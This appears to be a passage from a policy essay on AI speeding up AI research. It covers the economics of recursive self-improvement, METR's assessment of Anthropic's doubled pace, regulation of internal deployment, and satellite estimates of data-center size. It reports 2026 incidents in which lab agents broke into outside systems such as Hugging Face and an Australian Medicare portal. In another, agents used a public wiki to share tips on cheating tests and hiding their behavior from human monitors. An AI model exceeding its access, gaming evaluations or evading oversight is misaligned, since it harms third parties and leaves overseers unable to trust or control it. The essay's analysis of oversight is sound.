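A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if AI speeds up the work of building better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits the idea of such a speedup to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. Human researchers, AI agents and automated tests can together carry out this process, now called recursive self-improvement, without any program rewriting its own code. It requires that discoveries in one round make the next round more productive, and AI could do a growing share of a lab's research without that happening.

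The best outside evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. Whether a doubled pace could become a runaway feedback loop depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and on how much progress a lab can make by adding researchers without adding chips.

### Returns to research effort

Software here means everything that improves AI without extra chips, such as better training methods or code that uses chips more efficiently. Software quality doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling usually takes more effort than the one before.

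The number r measures how fast software gets harder to improve. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. If r is 1, the lab has to double cumulative effort to double its software quality. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple cumulative effort. In general, doubling quality requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r).

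If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software quality lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the lab does research twice as fast. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

If r is 1.5, that factor is 0.79, and progress accelerates. A lab whose first doubling took a year would need nine and a half months for the second and six weeks for the tenth. All ten, a thousandfold improvement, would take about four years and four months. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows. The second doubling would take 16 months, the tenth more than 14 years, and all ten about 53 years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling would take one year.

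Taken literally, an r of 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in under five years, which is impossible. As software approached the limit of what the chips could do, r would have to fall below 1 and the explosion would end. How far the software improved before then would matter to a firm trying to outgrow its host state.

### The compute bottleneck

This calculation leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, and those tests use chips. If the lab multiplies its researchers without adding chips, they will end up waiting for experiments to run.

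Economists describe this trade-off with the formula

Output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the chips available for experiments, L is research labor, human or AI, and ρ (rho) sets how well one can stand in for the other. Set K and L to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1, then hold K there and let AI raise L. When ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, and output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

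| AI labor compared with the start | Speed of research if ρ = −1 | Speed of research if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10.4 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times |

With ρ at −1, a lab that built an unlimited workforce of AI researchers would only double its research speed, and a tenfold increase in labor would achieve most of that gain. With ρ at −0.2, the same unlimited workforce would eventually make research 32 times faster, which on its own would turn a three-month head start into eight years of progress. If ρ is zero or positive, the formula sets no ceiling on the speedup.

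Better software also lets a lab run each experiment on fewer chips, which has the same effect as adding chips. The ceiling could therefore rise as research went on, unless researchers needed ever larger experiments to learn anything new.

### What economists have estimated

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give what they call the first empirical estimate of how well research labor can replace compute at frontier labs. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With compute fixed, the speedup from adding AI labor has no ceiling if σ is above 1, but if σ is near 0 the ceiling is close to 1 and extra AI labor barely helps.

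In the researchers' baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could go ahead on existing chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, they estimated a σ of about 0, which would make compute a nearly absolute bottleneck. They warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews this and other work. It concludes, based on limited data and simplified models, that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, meaning r is probably greater than 1. It calls the evidence on compute mixed. The available data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

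The main question is therefore whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result at full size, AI labor can make a lot of progress on a fixed number of chips. But if the important surprises appear only at full size, the lab with the most chips has an advantage that clever software cannot replace.

AI also has to be able to do all or nearly all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology. It lets a lab get more AI research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the remaining human tasks limit how fast a project can go. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go five times faster, and extra AI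 copies would not speed it up further. If AI could do 95 percent, it would go 20 times faster. The paper's model leaves out bottlenecks from training and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add further limits. A lab could run short of human labor, chips to run its AI researchers, chips for experiments or training, or data. A shortage of any one could weaken the loop even if the others were plentiful.

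### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Economists working from public data can say little about which of these limits constrain a lab. METR had a better chance of finding out because it could examine Anthropic's internal records. About two and a half full-time METR staff did so from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and looked at test scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

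METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the team held this view and some members disagreed.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anyone estimating r or ρ for a real lab would need similar information.

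Anthropic says the details could speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide how far ahead it was could make the same one.

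METR disclosed other weaknesses in its review. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. It did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models whose scores it studied.

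### The benchmark trend

The main public evidence is a trend in test scores. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

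The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also analyzed the data in other ways, including with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the scores alone cannot establish a doubling. METR's conclusion relies heavily on evidence it could not publish.

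When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure would partly reflect the other companies' tuning.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The scores of recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Brinsa similarly reports that these models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a one-time jump.

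All the tests use tasks with checkable answers. AI may be improving more slowly at choosing which research problem to work on, a skill that is harder to score and may be the last part of the job that people keep. METR says it is unsure how well its result applies to broader work. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly all their tasks.

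### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

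If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Hiring may explain the rest of the increase, though one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

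Employees' own estimates of their productivity gains are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

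Other estimates of individual productivity are lower. METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in the spring, and the median participant reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value and working three times as fast. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this claim in its strongest sense means Anthropic would be indifferent between having the AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included, without it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

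Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's models could make training code run about three times as fast as the original in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. It notes that nobody has audited these numbers, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

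Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the code figure to estimate the effect on research. He calculates that if each line is as good and as wordy as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and AI tends to make it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

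Individual staff can become much more productive while the overall pace of progress only doubles. In the formula, 12 times as much labor on a fixed supply of chips makes research 1.8 times faster if ρ is −1 and three times faster if ρ is −0.2. Forecasting further speedups therefore requires knowing how much labor increased. If it took 12 times as much labor to double research output, ρ is about −0.8, and unlimited AI labor would raise the speed only to about 2.3 times. If it took four times as much, ρ is about 0, and more AI labor could keep speeding research up without limit.

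This is a rough illustration, because Anthropic's chips were not fixed and the formula gives chips and labor equal weight. Still, it shows that the largest speedup figures are a reason to expect a ceiling on the pace of progress. If staff really are 12 times faster but the models are improving only twice as fast, something other than labor is holding the company back.

METR looked for such limits and, according to Mowshowitz's quotations from its report, saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. It said that its view of individual bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding on bottlenecks.

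### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version that took effect in July, as summarized in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase.

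The company's public position moved toward that threshold over the autumn. In August it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed a doubling overall. METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. By early November, Anthropic had stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

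METR published a separate review of that August report on the same day as its main assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

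Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already met the definition of dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Whether she is right depends on the comparison period as well as the speedup. METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with the company's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as a reason its figure may be too high. Compared with a faster period, the same recent progress would be less than a twofold speedup.

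METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in its review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked substantial acceleration that might come well before full automation. By the autumn, Anthropic was describing such acceleration.

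Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its figures. Investors may like to hear that its AI builds better AI, and the company was about to sell them shares. But passing its own threshold invites demands for more safeguards and a slower pace. Outside measurement is better evidence than the company's own statements, even with large parts redacted.

### Claude's share of the work and OpenAI's intern

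In September, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads," meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgment of its own work.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations are fragile because a share that rises from nothing often grows more slowly as it reaches the harder tasks, and the loop depends on those tasks. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, the lab may not become much faster if people still take as long over the other three quarters.

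In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents needed human intervention. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI's pace.

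Ramez Naam, a technology writer and one of the doubters, argued in a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had stayed flat. The public record gives him some support, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the trend that Epoch AI's top score has followed since 2024.

Naam's evidence and METR's finding are partly compatible. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own slower past, and a company that catches up with the industry will accelerate even if the industry does not. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests this explains some of the gap. METR also had scores for models that the public index omits. If those models broke the trend, the break should appear in public scores once Anthropic releases them or better ones. Claude Fable 5.2 came out five days after METR's report and put Anthropic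 only narrowly ahead of OpenAI.

### What a doubled pace implies about a runaway loop

A lab can double its pace without starting a feedback loop. Suppose research effort had been doubling every year, and AI then doubled it overnight, with no further feedback. Progress would at first be twice as fast. But the extra research would use up good ideas sooner, and as cumulative effort caught up, progress would be only a third faster than the old pace after one year and about a seventh faster after two. These figures are the same for any value of r.

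With a loop, the pace would keep rising, because better models would do more of the next round's research. After a single year, this can look much like a one-time boost. A second measurement in late 2027, with the same tests and comparison period, would separate the two much better than the first could. The speedup should have grown to 3x or more if there is a loop, and shrunk from 2x toward 1x if the boost happened only once, unless Anthropic had kept adding people and chips at an unusual rate.

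METR has some evidence, which it could not share in detail, that some growth rates had recently risen again, and it lists this as a reason its estimate may be too low. Because of diminishing returns, it had expected that a marked acceleration would need a remarkable increase in inputs other than compute, so its staff had to explain what had increased. AI labor is the obvious answer, but Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with only early signs of AI making important contributions by itself.

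The assessment does not test progress on a fixed stock of chips, the case that matters most for a software-only explosion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute kept growing at its ordinary rate throughout. A lab that needed new chips each quarter would find it much harder to accelerate out of its government's reach than one that could do so with the chips it already had.

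*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published two months before METR's report, surveyed the evidence and concluded that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's finding is compatible with that conclusion, but also with the threshold being a long way off.

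Cotra takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration compounds, in which case, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz places Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a story in which AI alone about doubles the overall pace of progress by January 2027. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic in October 2026, three months earlier, but that figure includes more than AI's contribution. METR guesses that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times, which is roughly on schedule.

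Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is more measured. He considers the central finding significant despite its limitations, because AI appears to help researchers build better AI faster and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year. The public evidence supports little beyond this. The second condition for a firm to outgrow its state holds in a weak form, since AI now speeds up AI research at one lab, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

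The strong form requires a speedup that keeps growing and that rivals don't share. METR examined only Anthropic, and AI may be speeding up its rivals just as much.

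## The 2026 agent incidents and what officials knew about AI used inside the labs

METR could study Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic gave it access. Governments mostly depend on the labs for access too, and a firm is much more likely to outgrow its host state if officials don't learn in time what its AI can do. In 2026, agents at several labs got into outsiders' computer systems during internal tests. Who found out about these incidents, and when, is good evidence of how much officials know about AI that a lab uses only in-house.

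### Agents that reached outside systems

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic announced it on July 30 |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | About two months, including part of June | OpenAI did not say | Journalists reported it by September 7 |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10 |
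| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 |

The Australian case is the best documented, because in November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order. OpenAI had given an agent a question about medical spending, using an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

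OpenAI reviewed billions of training and test runs and had recorded the breach by August 12, 55 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to tell Australia, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts." OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for about two thirds of the 84 days before it told Australia.

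The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency at first rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and, by Marles' account, did not mention the breach.

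On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track," which allows delay on security grounds. OpenAI may therefore take longest to publish the cases that matter most to a government.

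The order of discovery was different at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The National (2026) reported that Hugging Face went to law enforcement once it noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). American officials may have known about the attack before OpenAI did, though presumably not whose agents were involved. The FBI would not tell The National whether OpenAI had reported the matter itself. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on July 30 that OpenAI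 had since disclosed access to accounts on four other services.

In the German case, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on a largely dormant programming wiki that anyone can edit, swapping tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behavior from human monitors. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Representative Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

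Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three models broke into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The company's explanation to Congress was less reliable than its announcement. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence that the models had bad goals, and later walked this back. Common Dreams (2026) also names Meta among the companies whose models broke through their developers' safeguards.

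None of these companies seems to have been hiding its strongest model from the government. OpenAI was slow partly because it did not know what its own agents were doing, which weakens the case for relying on companies to report to officials. In all four cases, outsiders could find traces that the agents had left on other people's computers, but a model that stays on the company's own servers and helps design the next model leaves no such traces.

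### Models used only in-house

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The system is no longer being built, and staff use it for real work. Companies often remove safeguards from these versions, because employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers and a model that never refuses is more useful for research. They may also let the model read private code, change experiments and start training runs. The version inside the lab can therefore be more dangerous than the version on sale, even when both use the same weights.

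Governments have tended to focus on the AI models that companies sell. The White House restricted Anthropic's release of models in June, and later OpenAI's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The model that entered the Medicare portal in June was internal, so limits on release would not have applied to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned about this a year and a half earlier. Testing before release suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer, but an AI model can do harm while the company is still testing it, or if someone steals it.

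Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, gave the fullest early account of the problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The report starts from the claim that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. If those systems speed up research, a company could gain a great deal of power without outsiders detecting it. Apollo Research treats this as a separate danger from losing control of the AI, since it could happen even if the AI did exactly what the company's leaders wanted.

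Anthropic already has models of the kind Apollo Research had in mind. The Indian Express reports that METR saw scores for three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 was still unreleased on November 5, at least three months after its training ended, although Anthropic had put other new models on sale in the meantime. An official who followed only public releases could have missed the recent acceleration, which Mowshowitz notes is clear only when the internal models are counted.

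Officials learned from METR that these models exist, through an arrangement that Anthropic was free to refuse. They know much less about what the models can do.

### What the law requires

American law on AI use inside the labs consists mainly of state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, and Kwon and Casper compared them with the EU's rules in January 2026. New York finalized its act after that comparison, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), so details of the act may have changed.

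| Rule | What companies must do about internal use | What officials still lack |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Send confidential risk summaries every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days | Test data and any independent check |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Register, send the same summaries and report incidents within 72 hours | Test data, any independent check, and a list of internal models |
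| EU AI Act and code of practice | Keep a general safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or two for the worst | Detailed model reports, which are due only when a model goes on the market |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable; signatories promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Any legal power to make a company comply |

Some duties in the two state laws depend on terms that neither law defines, such as using a model "extensively." Neither law specifies which changes to a model require an update between quarterly reports. Anthropic finished three models in about four months, so a summary could be out of date within weeks of an official reading it. A third state measure, Illinois's SB 315, is also about transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and Anthropic supported all three.

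Kwon and Casper read the EU act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. They call this exemption narrow, but research is hard to separate from ordinary operations in a lab whose main product is AI research, and a company could argue that a model working only on its successor is exempt.

Reporting deadlines would have been of limited help in 2026. A 15-day limit running from discovery would have forced OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by August 27, two weeks before it did, but would not have shortened the 55 days when the company was unaware of it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not have covered the 2026 incidents anyway. The US government could only ask OpenAI for information about such incidents, whereas the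 European Commission was entitled to it. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when.

At the federal level there is little beyond the White House accord of September 29 (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). A 2025 bill would let regulators request code and weights, but according to Kwon and Casper its penalties would apply only once a company released a system. Regulators would also need to know already which company to ask.

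### Evaluators who work inside the company

US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site at power plants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something closer to this for AI. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei wrote the essay in September because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

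Embedded evaluators could close much of the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know, because they would not have to wait for a victim to complain and could notice a new internal model when the staff did. Anthropic has started working with them, and OpenAI has promised something similar. But Mowshowitz writes in his reply to Amodei's second essay that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect and real access is expensive and annoying.

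Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state and have its legal powers. AI evaluators come from outside organizations such as METR, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate, but limited them to roughly the week of the breach and a few days at its offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how hard they can press a company without losing access. They can still disagree openly, as METR did in its May review of Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator whose access was required by law would have less to lose by publishing such criticism.

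### The power to block and the waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, along with four other rules. The rule most relevant to secrecy would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out mandatory tests. The state could block a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching improvements in safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

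He also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI took 55 days to find out what its agent had done in Australia, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before the company discovered the problem, and a 60-day wait would have ended just after. A 90-day wait would also use up most of a typical lead over rivals, so a company is unlikely to adopt one alone. The waiting period begins only when a company admits that it has finished a model powerful enough to count, so it depends on outside evaluators who can check.

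Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without people, and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection is fair, since a company could use older models during the wait to prepare its next round of experiments. But a government worried about being overtaken would still benefit from two or three months' notice of a much stronger model, even if progress afterwards is fast.

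Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that approving models one at a time can work, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval. Their objection applies more to relying on the tests than to the duty to disclose, because officials can learn that a model exists, and what its maker uses it for, without being able to predict its behavior. Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, thinks slowing down is not enough.

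Some critics in the industry worry about the state instead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had written at length about keeping AI under control but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also thinks rules that only companies with large legal departments can handle would protect the leading companies from new competitors. A state could abuse the power to block models, but a state that lacks this power and does not know what the labs are running has to fall back on cruder means, such as cutting the electricity.

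Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, liked most of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He noted that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override certain state laws and stop the government from blocking a model unless it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further. Calvin makes a more telling criticism, that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei has replied by pointing to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos, both of which involved some sacrifice.

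### Employees who speak out

Until the law lets officials see inside the labs, they depend heavily on employees for information. Without the employees who spoke to Reuters, the public would have had only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki. More than 1,300 staff at the leading American labs signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, two US policy researchers. But OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed that letter, and signing it takes much less courage than revealing what an employer wants to keep quiet. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but the New York act does not, according to Kwon and Casper's reading of it in January.

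In *AI 2027*, 200 researchers know about Agent-2's abilities. If each had a 1 percent chance of revealing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 87 percent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 percent. The real figures could differ a lot, because people who see a colleague come forward may be more willing to follow, but a smaller group will nearly always keep a secret better.

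Automation reduces the number of employees who know what happens inside a lab and could tell officials about it. Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and the engineers who would once have done that work may never see what an agent does overnight. The effect is probably small for now because, as Anthropic told METR, AI still mainly assists its researchers. If AI takes over most of the research, a company could run its strongest models with a few dozen people who understood what the models were doing, and officials would lose their best informal source when they had the most reason to want one.

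## Colossus 2 and whether a hidden surge would show from outside

Even without an informant inside an AI company, officials can often work out how much computing capacity it is adding by looking at its buildings, because AI chips need electricity and cooling. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of how well this works. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which began building it under the name xAI.

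### How outsiders measured Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization estimates a data center's size from public evidence. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements or satellite images of newly cleared land. From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but with rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup diesel generators and usually an electrical substation.

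The researchers then count the cooling units. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans, multiplies by the number of units, and allows for heat from other equipment. This gives the site's IT power, the electricity its computers can use. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 cooling units at Colossus 2 on August 22, 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 on September 8. Both concluded that the units could support about 200 megawatts (MW).

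Companies also need air-quality permits for backup generators and gas turbines, and the applications often list how many buildings they plan. These applications can give early notice of a site's size, but companies do not always keep to their permits. According to Cleanview, the permit for Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data center in Memphis, covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photos showed 35. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that the company put the turbines for Colossus 2 just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

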